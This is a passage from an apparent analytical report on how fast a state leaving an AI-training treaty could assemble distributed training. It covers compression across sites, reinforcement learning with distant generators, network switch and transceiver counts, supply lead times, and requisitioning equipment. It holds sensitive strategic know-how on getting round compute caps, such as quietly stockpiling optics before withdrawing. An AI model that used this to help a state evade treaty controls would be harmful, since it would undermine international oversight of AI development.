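The software shrinks the updates by dividing them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its rough value and 12 for its position. The software saves what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes are eventually sent. The compressed update is 146 times smaller than the full update would be in 32-bit numbers, or 73 times smaller than in 16-bit numbers.

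Peers trained for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds communicating, so training took up 94.5% of the time, the figure in the table. At these settings, the whole run would have taken about 80 days, including a little over four days of communication.

The published connection speeds don't fit this result. One compressed update is about 16 gigabits, and a peer has to download the updates of up to 19 others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, that would take ten minutes, and the GPUs would compute only two-thirds of the time. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit was actually 500 megabytes (4 gigabits) per second.

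Even with the faster connections, a state couldn't expect the same 94.5% in a frontier run. Each peer had only a few GPUs, so a step took 40 seconds and exchanges were far apart. If 20 large sites trained a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps and the same compression, each site would download about 4.2 terabits per round. If computing and communication didn't overlap, the chips would compute 78% of the time with 100 Gbit/s links and 26% with 10 Gbit/s links.

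The compression also saves less data as the number of sites grows. Every site downloads every other site's update separately, because each site chooses different numbers to send and the sum would be much larger than a single update. With more than about 150 sites, each would download more data than in a ring all-reduce with uncompressed 16-bit numbers. A state with hundreds of facilities would have to group them first or add up the updates in some other way.

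The finished model is comparable to conventional models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% and LLM360's K2 scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% and 82.9%. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as many tokens, but Lidin and colleagues note that the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model synchronously on the same data, so the method's effect on model quality at this size remains unknown. The comparison models are also old. Readers would have been pleased with a model like this in 2023 or 2024, according to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*.

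Two vendors claim larger scales in their own marketing. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos AI announces distributed pretraining at 100 billion parameters. It criticizes Covenant-72B's design for requiring every peer to hold the full model, which takes a server costing about $50 an hour. 0G, a blockchain company, says its DiLoCoX training framework scales to 107 billion parameters.

### Epoch AI's forecast for internet training

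Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, but would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to keep these runs below the frontier this decade. The largest network active at the time, the one behind Covenant-72B, had about one three-hundredth of the computing capacity of a leading data center. Two earlier projects suggest how far such networks might grow:

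- Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computer time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that would be enough for a run of about 2e25 FLOP.
- Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, which could train a model with about 3e27 FLOP.

From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. Frontier companies are unlikely to contribute to this growth, because they can afford data centers that train models more efficiently.

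Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B, reported 15 months after INTELLECT-1, used about eight times as much computing. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced about a 40-fold increase over that period. Epoch AI had already estimated that the largest earlier runs used up to 6e23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B.

A state using its own chips wouldn't have to guard against dishonest participants, but training many copies would still reduce the model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that matching the quality of a single copy would take 1.5 times as much computing with eight copies and six times as much with 10,000. At this rate, 23 copies would need about 1.8 times as much and 200 copies about 2.8 times. These estimates may be too high for large models, since the penalty with four copies was only about 6% at 10 billion parameters.

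### Missing efficiency figures

Companies haven't published efficiency figures for multi-site training, so it is hard to judge how well it works. A company would have little reason to announce that it lost weeks to a bad link between regions, and it might not want competitors to know how it solved the problem. Meta was more open about training in one building. Training of its largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, a figure cited in *Agora*. Li and colleagues don't give a comparable count for the runs across several buildings.

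Transformer infers from companies' push for giant data centers that spreading a run across sites must carry a large penalty. That inference is weak because a single campus is also easier to staff, repair and manage, so a company might prefer one even if the penalty were only a few percent. Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. He took such moves by Microsoft and OpenAI as a sign that they had worked out how to train across data centers. In 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all preparing to train across several campuses, but Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they adopt such training.

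Projects that train models over the internet want to attract participants and investors, so they advertise the share of time their chips spend computing. That figure doesn't account for any loss in model quality or for how fast each peer computes. A server running at a fifth of its peak speed can still be busy 95% of the time.

Companies also choose which sites to connect, and they prepare the links in advance. Microsoft used some fiber it had acquired years earlier and laid more before the Wisconsin site opened. A state that leaves an agreement would have to start with whatever sites and fiber it already has, including data centers not built for training.

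## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data across separate sites

Much of modern training consists of running a model, and a data center built to answer customers' requests does this well, though it may have poor links to other sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a checker scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Developers also have models write synthetic data, which is text for later training. Chips at separate sites can do most of this work without exchanging data.

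### Generating and learning

Developers often divide the chips for reinforcement learning into two groups. Generators run the current model on many tasks at once. Learners collect the scored attempts, compute gradients and update the weights, which the generators then load for the next round. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a state can put generators wherever it has chips.

In pretraining, each forward pass comes with a backward pass. Kryś and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1,000 to 1, because the model writes an attempt one token at a time, with a forward pass for each. This ratio overstates the difference in work, since a pass for one new token takes much less computation than a pass over a whole text, so time is a better guide. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, put generation at over 70%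 of the total time. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they cite a generation time of 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a training step that took almost four hours.

Generators also need less memory than learners. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill the memory of 25 H100s, and the attempts in progress take up some more. A training copy needs at least 75 H100s. Some facilities too small to hold a training copy could therefore still generate attempts.

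### Traffic in one cycle

Suppose the generators produce 100 million tokens between updates. Each token takes four bytes, and the learners also need the probability the model gave it, which takes another four. The attempts total 0.8 gigabytes, or 6.4 gigabits. The new weights total 16,000 gigabits, and every generating site needs a full copy.

The table gives the bandwidth needed if each transfer takes the whole interval between updates. The third column assumes that the learners send only the weights that changed, about 48 gigabytes.

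| Time between updates | All weights, to each site | Changed weights, to each site | Attempts, from all sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 267 Gbit/s | 6.4 Gbit/s | 107 Mbit/s |
| 10 minutes | 27 Gbit/s | 640 Mbit/s | 11 Mbit/s |
| 1 hour | 4.4 Gbit/s | 107 Mbit/s | 1.8 Mbit/s |
| 4 hours | 1.1 Gbit/s | 27 Mbit/s | 0.4 Mbit/s |

Synchronous pretraining of the same model across two sites needs 3.2 Tbit/s, 12 times the largest figure in the table.

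With 20 generating sites, the learners' site would send 20 copies of the weights if it sent them to each site directly. It can instead send one copy that the other sites pass on, or upload one copy to cloud storage.

The attempts can take up more space with mixture-of-experts models. Generators and learners may choose different experts for the same token because of tiny numerical differences, which makes the updates noisier. The generators can return a list of the experts they used so that the learners use the same ones, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. With 60 mixture-of-experts layers, eight experts per token and two bytes for each choice, the list adds 96 gigabytes per cycle. That is twice the size of the changed weights, but each generating site sends only part of the list and receives all the changed weights. With more than two generating sites, each still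 receives more than it sends.

Generating synthetic data requires even less coordination. The generators load the weights once and can return the text at any time. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which a 10 Gbit/s link can carry in about nine hours.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Generators usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart. Reinforcement learning uses very small updates, because larger ones make training unstable. If a weight of 0.75 moves by 0.000003 in the same direction each step, its rounded value changes after about 650 steps. The learners keep a more precise 32-bit copy in which the small changes add up.

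Several teams measured how many rounded values change with each update:

- Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found about 1% in models of up to 7 billion parameters.
- Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, found less than 2% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters.
- Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found at most about 2% in four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

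The learners send each changed value with its position, which takes six bytes instead of two. If 1% of the values change, the message is 3% of the size of the full weights, and compression can roughly halve the message. For the 671-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues calculate that the transfer shrinks from 1,342 gigabytes to about 31 without compression.

The generators end up with the same weights as after a full transfer, so the method does not reduce quality. The compression used to pretrain Covenant-72B, by contrast, delays sending most of each update.

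How much data developers save by sending only the changed values depends on what they train. Some leave the model as it is and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reports that about 61% of an adapter's values changed between updates, so sending only those reduced the data sent by just 16%. But the whole adapter was only 139.5 megabytes.

Finding the changes also takes time. In tests with 32 training GPUs, Jiang and colleagues estimate that sending everything is faster above about 200 Gbit/s between clusters, so a state with good links could skip the extra software.

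### Tests and runs with distant generators

| Run or test | Parameters | Connection | Sending all weights | Sending changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Internet | 62 GB, 14 minutes | – |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | Internet | 14 GB | 0.108 GB |
| Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | 0.1–10 Gbit/s | 44.5 GB | 2.5–2.9 GB |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion | Two cloud regions, up to 5 Gbit/s per server | 87.5 minutes | 2.5–5 minutes |
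| Cursor, Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Cloud storage, US and Europe | – | "a handful of gigabytes" |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run sent full weights to volunteers' machines at about 0.6 Gbit/s on average. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seems to do worse than the one it started from. They don't know whether the cause is the distance between machines or a more general problem with reinforcement learning.

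Miahi and Belilovsky trained models on mathematics and programming problems, with generators around the world. Scores on held-out problems rose steadily in all the runs. They calculate that chips could stay busy 90% of the time with a 0.2 Gbit/s link if updates were 50 seconds apart, whereas sending full weights would need 20 Gbit/s.

The test by Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, gives the best basis for an efficiency factor. A full transfer of 87.5 minutes, added to Kimi K2's step of almost four hours, would lengthen training by 37%, for an efficiency factor of 0.73. Sending only the changes would lengthen it by 1% to 2%, for a factor of 0.98 or 0.99. The test used a dummy trillion-parameter model with changes at random positions, but it changed 3% to 5% of the values, more than the team measured in real training.

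Composer 2 is the strongest evidence because Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained it for its customers. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot AI model, and used GPUs in three regions. After every step, the learners uploaded the changes to cloud storage, and generators in the US and Europe downloaded them without any direct connection to the learners. These uploads are much smaller than the 48 gigabytes calculated above, probably in part because Cursor used a 4-bit format for much of the model. Fewer stored values change in coarser formats. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07% of values changed in an 8-bit format, compared with 0.6% in BF16.

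The finished model scored 61.3% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Generators and test environments failed several times, sometimes completely, without stopping the run. Cursor doesn't say how long the same training would have taken at one site.

### Stale weights

Generators can keep working with old weights while new ones arrive, but the learners then train on attempts by an outdated model, and training becomes unstable if that model is too far out of date. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum lag of about eight updates.

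Sending the full weights of a trillion-parameter model over a 10 Gbit/s link takes 27 minutes. If the learners update every five minutes, the generators' weights would be five to ten updates old, which is around the limit for staleness. Sending only the changed weights takes about 40 seconds, so the link would add less than one update of delay.

Long tasks leave generators with outdated weights even on a single campus. By the end of a two-hour attempt, the weights are 24 updates old. Cursor reduces this lag by letting generators switch to new weights during an attempt.

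### How developers divide their compute

Frontier developers don't publish how much computing they spend on pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The public evidence is indirect:

- SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all its gains over 18 months came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. This shows how far a developer can get without a new pretraining run, but it doesn't give a share of compute.
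- Cursor spent more computing on reinforcement learning for its earlier model Composer 1.5 than the pretraining of the base model had used, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). This marketing post extends the claim to frontier developers in general, without good evidence.
- Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the final runs of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with everything they spent on research computing. That is a different split, but it matters here because much of the rest goes to experiments, and a state can run separate experiments at separate sites.

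Epoch AI says there is limited data on how reinforcement learning scales. It thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, so older estimates may no longer hold. Based on this evidence, reinforcement learning and synthetic data could plausibly take up anywhere from a small part of a frontier training run to well over half.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of a training run's time than of its FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a run that uses half its FLOP for reinforcement learning spends two-thirds of its time on it.

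The larger the share of a run spent generating, the less time a state loses by having its chips at separate sites. Suppose that slow links halve the speed of pretraining and learning but hardly affect generating. A run that would take 100 days on one campus takes 200 days if it is all pretraining, and 120 days if generating makes up 80 of the original 100 days.

While crews install links for pretraining, the state's sites could also generate synthetic data with an existing model or train that model further with reinforcement learning. If the existing model is good enough, the state might not need a new pretraining run.

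### Where tightly connected chips are still needed

Skipping pretraining would probably make the model weaker. Cursor gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has since fixed the problems with its pretraining, so larger base models are again a source of progress. A state that wants to match such models has to finish pretraining a new one before it can start reinforcement learning on it.

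The learners also need fast links to one another, because they exchange gradients as in pretraining. If chips divide in the same proportion as Kimi K2's time, 6,500 out of 50,000 (13%) would be learners. That many chips may fit at the state's largest site. If they don't, the state needs a fast network between several sites or has to synchronize rarely during training.

Miahi and Belilovsky tested rare synchronization with four groups of learners and models of up to 7 billion parameters. In most cases the results were close to those of synchronous training. But the groups could take only four to eight steps between exchanges before training became unstable, compared with 30 or more in pretraining, because the generators received new weights only at each exchange. Even with changes too small to matter left out, each group needed about 2.6 Gbit/s for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13 times as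 much as a generating site.

Training methods could also change. Epoch AI warns that a new method with heavier communication could give the advantage back to single campuses.

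## Switches and optical transceivers: quantities and lead times

A state needs a fast network inside every site where chips compute gradients, and switches at both ends of every link between sites, whether it pretrains a new model or relies on reinforcement learning. A state with plenty of chips may still be short of switches, optical transceivers, or both. The wait for them depends less on how many it needs than on whether it has to order new equipment or can divert equipment from other uses.

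### Layers of switches

A switch is a box with a fixed number of ports that forwards each packet toward its destination. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, the chip inside many of the fastest switches, moves 102.4 Tbit/s, enough for 256 ports of 400 Gbit/s, twice as many as the previous generation. Almost every major cloud company building AI clusters now uses Tomahawk 6, according to a Broadcom executive quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CLS Stock Jumps 12% As Broadcom AI Call Sparks Switch Rally*.

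A switch can connect at most as many chips as it has ports, so engineers stack switches in layers to connect more. In a two-layer network, each switch in the lower layer (a leaf) uses half its ports for chips and half for switches in the upper layer (spines). Every leaf connects to every spine, and a packet passes through at most three switches. If each switch has k ports, the network can have k leaves with k/2 chips each, or k²/2 chips in all. With 128-port switches, that is 8,192 chips. A third layer raises the limit to k³/4, or about 524,000 chips.

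Each added layer also adds links. A leaf that takes in 64 chips at full speed needs 64 links up to the spines, or the chips can't all send to distant partners at once. The same holds between the spines and a third layer. At full capacity, therefore,

**links = chips × layers** and **switches = chips × (2 × layers − 1) / ports per switch**

The second formula follows because each layer of switches below the top uses two ports per chip, one facing down and one facing up, and the top layer uses one. Each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends, so going from two layers to three raises the number of transceivers by half.

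### Counts for 100,000 chips

The table assumes that each chip has one 400-gigabit port, that every link is optical, and that one 800-gigabit transceiver serves two link ends. It leaves out spares and the servers' separate networks for storage and outside traffic.

| Design | Layers | Switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-port switches, full capacity | 3 | 3,900 | 300,000 |
| 128-port switches, a quarter of full capacity in the top layer | 3 | 2,700 | 225,000 |
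| 256-port switches, full capacity | 3 | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Two parallel networks of 512-port switches | 2 | 1,200 | 200,000 |

In the last design, each chip splits its port into two 200 Gbit/s ports and sends half its traffic over each of two networks. A Tomahawk 6 switch has 512 ports at that speed, so two layers of switches can connect 131,000 chips without a third layer.

A large cluster thus needs two or three transceivers per chip and one switch for every 25 to 85 chips. Copper cables can replace optics over a few meters, so the cluster would need 100,000 fewer transceivers if every chip were that close to its leaf switch. Using separate 400-gigabit modules at the chips would add as many as 50,000 transceivers, and using chips with 800-gigabit ports would double all the counts.

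The links between sites need much less of this equipment. Suppose 200 sites in a ring exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model over 100 Tbit/s links. Each site has two links, so its border switches need 200 Tbit/s of ports facing out and 200 Tbit/s facing in, which takes four Tomahawk 6 switches. The inward ports take 500 short-range transceivers. Together, the sites need 800 switches and 100,000 short-range transceivers, plus long-distance modules for the outward ports.

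A larger model or more chips would need more. Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optical business, estimates that AI work between data centers takes about 15 times the capacity of traditional traffic between them, and that links between racks take about 50 times, according to MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up*. That 15:50 ratio is close to 1:3, the most generous ratio among Meta's links between buildings.

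### Sites built for serving models

AI servers can have two networks. The front-end network carries customers' requests and stored data, and the back-end network carries traffic between chips. A company that only answers requests can often do so within one server or rack, so it may leave out the back-end network or build one with less capacity.

A site could use Nvidia's NVL72 racks but give each chip only 50 Gbit/s of bandwidth outside the rack instead of 400. The 72 chips in a rack have about 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a training copy of a trillion-parameter model, so only the gradients have to leave the rack. In an all-reduce among many racks, each rack sends almost twice the gradient's size, or 32 terabits. This takes 1.1 seconds at 400 Gbit/s per chip and 8.9 seconds at 50. If each training step needs five seconds of computation and overlaps perfectly with communication,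 the chips would be computing 56% of the time at the lower bandwidth.

Networking is harder at sites with older eight-chip servers. A training copy of the same model needs at least ten H100 servers, so the intermediate results of every microbatch also have to cross the low-bandwidth network.

The state could fix this without installing a full back-end network. At 200 Gbit/s per chip, the racks could exchange gradients in 2.2 seconds, which fits into the part of a five-second step when chips can send data while computing. For a site with 8,192 chips, a full two-layer network takes 192 switches and about 16,000 transceivers, and one with half the capacity takes 96 switches and about 8,000 transceivers.

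Some serving sites need less work than this. Developers often buy the same servers for training and serving, and a site with these servers already has the network cards and lacks only switches, cables and transceivers. Large mixture-of-experts models may also run across many chips when serving, and they then need a good back-end network to carry the token traffic between experts. Because the switches are general-purpose, engineers can turn a serving network into a training network mainly by changing its settings.

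### Inside a transceiver

An 800-gigabit transceiver typically takes in eight electrical signals of 100 Gbit/s from a switch or network card. A signal-processing chip (DSP) corrects the distortion they picked up on the circuit board. A laser supplies steady light, and a modulator varies its brightness to encode the data. At the far end of the fiber, photodiodes turn the light back into current, and an amplifier and a second DSP recover the bits.

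Manufacturers build the laser and modulator in two main ways. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines both on one chip, which suits the fastest modules and distances above 2 km, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*. In silicon photonics, the modulators sit on a silicon chip, and one separate continuous-wave laser (CW-DFB) can feed light to several of them.

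Both designs need indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light efficiently at the wavelengths fiber carries well. Silicon photonics uses fewer lasers but still needs some, because silicon emits almost no light.

Assembly is slow too, because machines have to align lasers, lenses and fibers to within about a micrometer. In April 2026, the market research firm TrendForce said transceiver output was limited by shortages of EMLs and continuous-wave lasers and by too little capacity for precise optical alignment, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 光模組市場明年衝260億美元*. It also said manufacturers were moving to designs without a DSP, mainly to save power. These designs would also avoid the DSP shortage that slowed at least one maker later that year.

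### Supply of lasers

TrendForce expects global production capacity for EMLs and continuous-wave lasers to double to about 50.7 million a month in 2026. Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric should account for 55% of this. The EML market is more concentrated, with Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric holding about 72%.

The 300,000 transceivers a state would need for a full three-layer network contain at most 2.4 million lasers, or only about 5% of one month's capacity. But other buyers have already reserved most of the output. Semiconductor Today names Nvidia, Google and Meta among them.

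Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that the company's optoelectronic products were sold out through early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable. Lumentum can't meet demand for some products through 2027 and expects a 30% shortfall on others through 2028. Hurlston said building new capacity takes three to five years.

Suppliers can be sold out while their output is still growing. According to RTTNews' *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News* (2026), Lumentum's revenue in the quarter reported in November was 136% higher than a year earlier, and the company expected to add about $350 million more in the next quarter. Higher prices probably explain some of the revenue growth, since the operating margin rose from 1.3% to 28.5%. The doubling of capacity in 2026 is easier to reconcile with Hurlston's three to five years if his figure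 refers to new factories, because companies can get more from existing ones, for example by using larger wafers, as Coherent is doing with 6-inch indium phosphide.

Other accounts agree that indium phosphide is scarce but differ on who controls it. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, puts supply 30% below customers' needs in July and writes that Lumentum and Coherent hold most of the world's capacity. That seems to conflict with TrendForce's list, which has Coherent outside the top three for lasers, unless the two sources are counting different things. Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described supply as tightly constrained in late November.

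In November, the chip company Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion. Marvell is a leading maker of DSPs for transceivers, so the deal would make one company a supplier of two of the scarce parts.

### Supply of finished transceivers

In August 2026, the American manufacturer Applied Optoelectronics said that customers wanted 20% to 40% more than it could supply, according to 권 (2026), in *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'*. At the time, it could make about 200,000 units a month and planned to reach 650,000 by the end of the year.

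Applied Optoelectronics (2026) reports that by November it could make almost 330,000 transceivers a month and had cut its year-end target to a little over 500,000 a month. It blamed construction problems, including delays in getting electrical power for its expansion in the United States. It still expects to pass one million a month by the end of 2027. At November's capacity, this mid-sized company could make the transceivers for a 100,000-chip cluster in about a month if it had the parts and no other customers.

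Customers had ordered about $400 million to $450 million of 1.6-terabit transceivers from Applied Optoelectronics, but the company thought a parts shortage might limit deliveries to $50 million to $70 million in the fourth quarter, according to MarketBeat's *What Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, a machine-written summary. At that rate, the orders would take six to nine quarters to fill. The actual wait should be shorter, because the company expects the supply of digital signal processors (DSPs), the main constraint, to improve substantially in the first quarter of 2027.

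Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer whose factories are mainly in Thailand, has the same trouble. 권 quotes its chief executive calling demand for transceivers and for links between data centers "insatiable." Chinese companies supply 66% of the world market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, so China would face a different problem from most other states.

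### Switches and switch chips

*IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) reports that buyers of data-center equipment in general used to wait 30 to 45 days and now wait six, 12 or 18 months. Switches are affected because they contain memory chips, which are in short supply. The research firm Gartner expects companies to pay over 20% more for network equipment in 2026 and doesn't expect prices to ease before late 2027 (CBINEWS, *IT基础设施短缺将持续至2027年底，企业如何渡过难关*, 2026). In July, *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) reported that circuit boards and passive components were scarce too. RETN, a network operator, says that companies running long-distance networks wait 12 to 15 months for optical equipment, up from about three (EconoTimes, *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices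 Up About 50%*, 2026).

These waits mostly apply to ordinary corporate buyers, who are served after the large cloud companies. Reports on supply at Arista, one of the largest makers of data-center switches, are mixed. Cooney (2026), in *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*, quotes its president in August as seeing "significant improvements" in supply after multiyear agreements with vendors. 赵, in *Arista Q2业绩超预期并大幅上调指引，高管直言“需求不是问题，供应是主要瓶颈”*, reports from the same earnings call that supply still limited sales and might stay tight until 2028. The two reports are compatible, since supply can improve and still fall short of demand. Arista's revenue in the following quarter was 58.5% higher than a year earlier, and it expects about $18.5 billion in 2027, including some $7 billion from AI networks, according to aktiencheck.de's *Arista Networks Quartalszahlen* (2026).

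Broadcom dominates the market for the chips inside these switches. In September, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had secured enough supply to meet its raised forecast for 2027, according to Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks* (2026). By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) listed wafers, optical components, circuit boards and advanced packaging as bottlenecks. Broadcom's statements cover its AI processors as well as its switch chips, and neither article gives a lead time for switch chips alone. Even a customer at the front of the queue waits several months, because fabricating, packaging and testing an advanced chip takes that long.

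The shortage has also reached office networks. The average price of a campus switch rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026, and some vendors couldn't fill all their orders, according to IT-Online's *Higher campus switch prices drive record revenue* (2026), which cites the research firm Dell'Oro. But 10-gigabit ports drove that market's growth, and a state would need 40 of them to match the bandwidth of one port on an AI chip.

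### Interests behind the reports of shortage

Most of this evidence comes from companies that gain when buyers fear a shortage, because they can raise prices and persuade customers to sign long contracts. Their shares also benefit. Applied Optoelectronics rose 3% overnight after Hurlston's remarks, and Lumentum had already gained 185% in the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, which is lobbying against a US ban on Chinese transceivers, also had a strong reason to describe the worst case when it told Reuters that without them AI chips "literally could just sit there."

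Market research isn't precise enough to settle the matter. Bank of America and TrendForce both put the transceiver market at $26 billion in 2026. For 2025, Bank of America gives less than $13 billion for all transceivers, while TrendForce gives $16.5 billion for those used in AI alone. The market doubled by Bank of America's figures and grew by 57% by TrendForce's. 권 also mentions a shortfall of up to 60% for some fast transceivers without saying who estimated it.

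Buyers' actions are better evidence. Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in 2026. The customer that signed a supply agreement with Applied Optoelectronics in October promised to buy at least 10% of its 1.6-terabit transceivers from the company for three years, though it provided no capital. Companies wouldn't make these commitments if they could buy the parts whenever they wanted. Still, buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need from several suppliers at once, which inflates the figures for unmet demand.

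Some of the shortages may also be brief. Bill Gartner expects suppliers to solve the shortage of pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long links, by the middle of 2027. A treaty that capped training for several years could ease the rest if companies then built fewer large clusters, though they might not, because serving models also takes chips, switches and optics. The lead times of 2026 come from a building boom, so a state that left an agreement in 2030 could face much shorter ones.

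A state that had just announced a run above the cap could also face an embargo. Other governments would probably try to stop sales to it, and the normal lead time for imported parts would then be irrelevant. The state would have to rely on its own factories and equipment already inside its borders.

### Taking equipment from other uses

A government that has decided to leave a treaty can put its own order first only if there are transceiver factories on its territory. It can then redirect their output, take finished goods from warehouses and stop exports. Even with a 30% shortfall, 70% of orders get filled, and the 300,000 transceivers for a very large cluster are a small share of that. A state that hosts only a company's headquarters can't requisition modules on an assembly line in another country.

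The other source is equipment already in use, some of which a state may be able to take from its existing training clusters. In a 100,000-chip cluster with a full-capacity network of 128-port switches, engineers could free nearly 1,200 switches and 75,000 transceivers by cutting the top layer to a quarter. That is enough for full back-end networks at four serving sites with 8,192 chips each. The cluster would then have the same 1:4 ratio between zones that Meta uses in some of its training networks. Engineers could free much less from a cluster built with that ratio.

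General cloud data centers also hold a lot of network equipment, but much of it is slower. If the state found only 100-gigabit transceivers, it would need 2.4 million of them for the three-layer network instead of 300,000, along with many more switch ports and fibers. Telecom operators have few suitable modules. Bill Gartner contrasted selling a few thousand optics to a telecom operator with a large cloud company's request for a million a month. Some newer switches have optics that can't be removed. Broadcom sells a version of Tomahawk 6 with the optics built into the same package as the switch chip, so crews would have to move the whole switch (Broadcom, 2026).

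Second-hand dealers could supply a little more. CBINEWS reports that the research firm Gartner advises companies to consider used and lease-return equipment. An executive quoted in IT Brew's *How hardware got scarce in 2026* (2026) says large cloud companies refresh their hardware at least once a year and that what they discard is still leading-edge for smaller firms. He was talking about computers and servers, but some used switches and transceivers presumably reach the market the same way.

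Requisitioning equipment avoids the wait in a queue but adds work, which is easier to estimate than the wait. Assuming that a technician needs ten minutes to remove and refit a transceiver and 20 minutes to lay, clean and test a link, a full three-layer network for 100,000 chips would take about 150,000 hours of work. That is 15 days for 1,000 people working ten hours a day. Both task times are guesses, and they leave out finding the equipment, trucking it, configuring the switches and tracking down faulty links. Tracking down faulty links can take weeks in a large cluster. On the other hand, the fastest frontier facility so far took about four months in all, a figure Finke cites, and that included far more than the network.

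| Way to get the equipment | Likely wait | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order for switches | 6–18 months | Memory, circuit boards, place in the queue |
| Ordinary order for fast transceivers | Several months to over a year | Lasers, DSPs, reserved capacity |
| Priority order at a domestic factory | 1–4 months | Parts in stock, testing |
| Requisition from sites in the same country | 1–3 months | Labor, matching speeds, testing |

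The last two rows are estimates from the arithmetic above. They assume that the state has the factories or spare equipment, and that nobody planned the transfer in advance. A government that had quietly drawn up an inventory, trained crews and stored transceivers before leaving could be faster. A few trucks could hold 300,000 transceivers.

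## China's production of optical transceivers and network equipment

Chinese companies assemble more than half of the world's optical transceivers, so if China left a treaty, its government could commandeer factories to make them. But these companies buy most of their fastest lasers and signal processors (DSPs) from American and Japanese suppliers, who would probably stop selling to them. How long China would wait for network equipment therefore depends on how many transceivers its factories could build from the parts they already have.

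### Market shares

Zhongji Innolight, based in Shandong province, is the largest maker of optical transceivers. Estimates of its share differ because they count different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) and Cignal AI (2026) measure share by revenue, and Newswav's *From optical modules to chips* covers only 800-gigabit modules. TrendForce, in a release carried by I-Connect007, measures share by factory capacity.

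| Maker | Share of the world total | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | About 27% | Revenue from data-center transceivers, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| Innolight | 34% | Revenue from optical components for data centers, first quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Innolight | Over 40% | 800-gigabit modules | Newswav |
| All Chinese makers | Over half | Modules shipped, 2025 | 권 |
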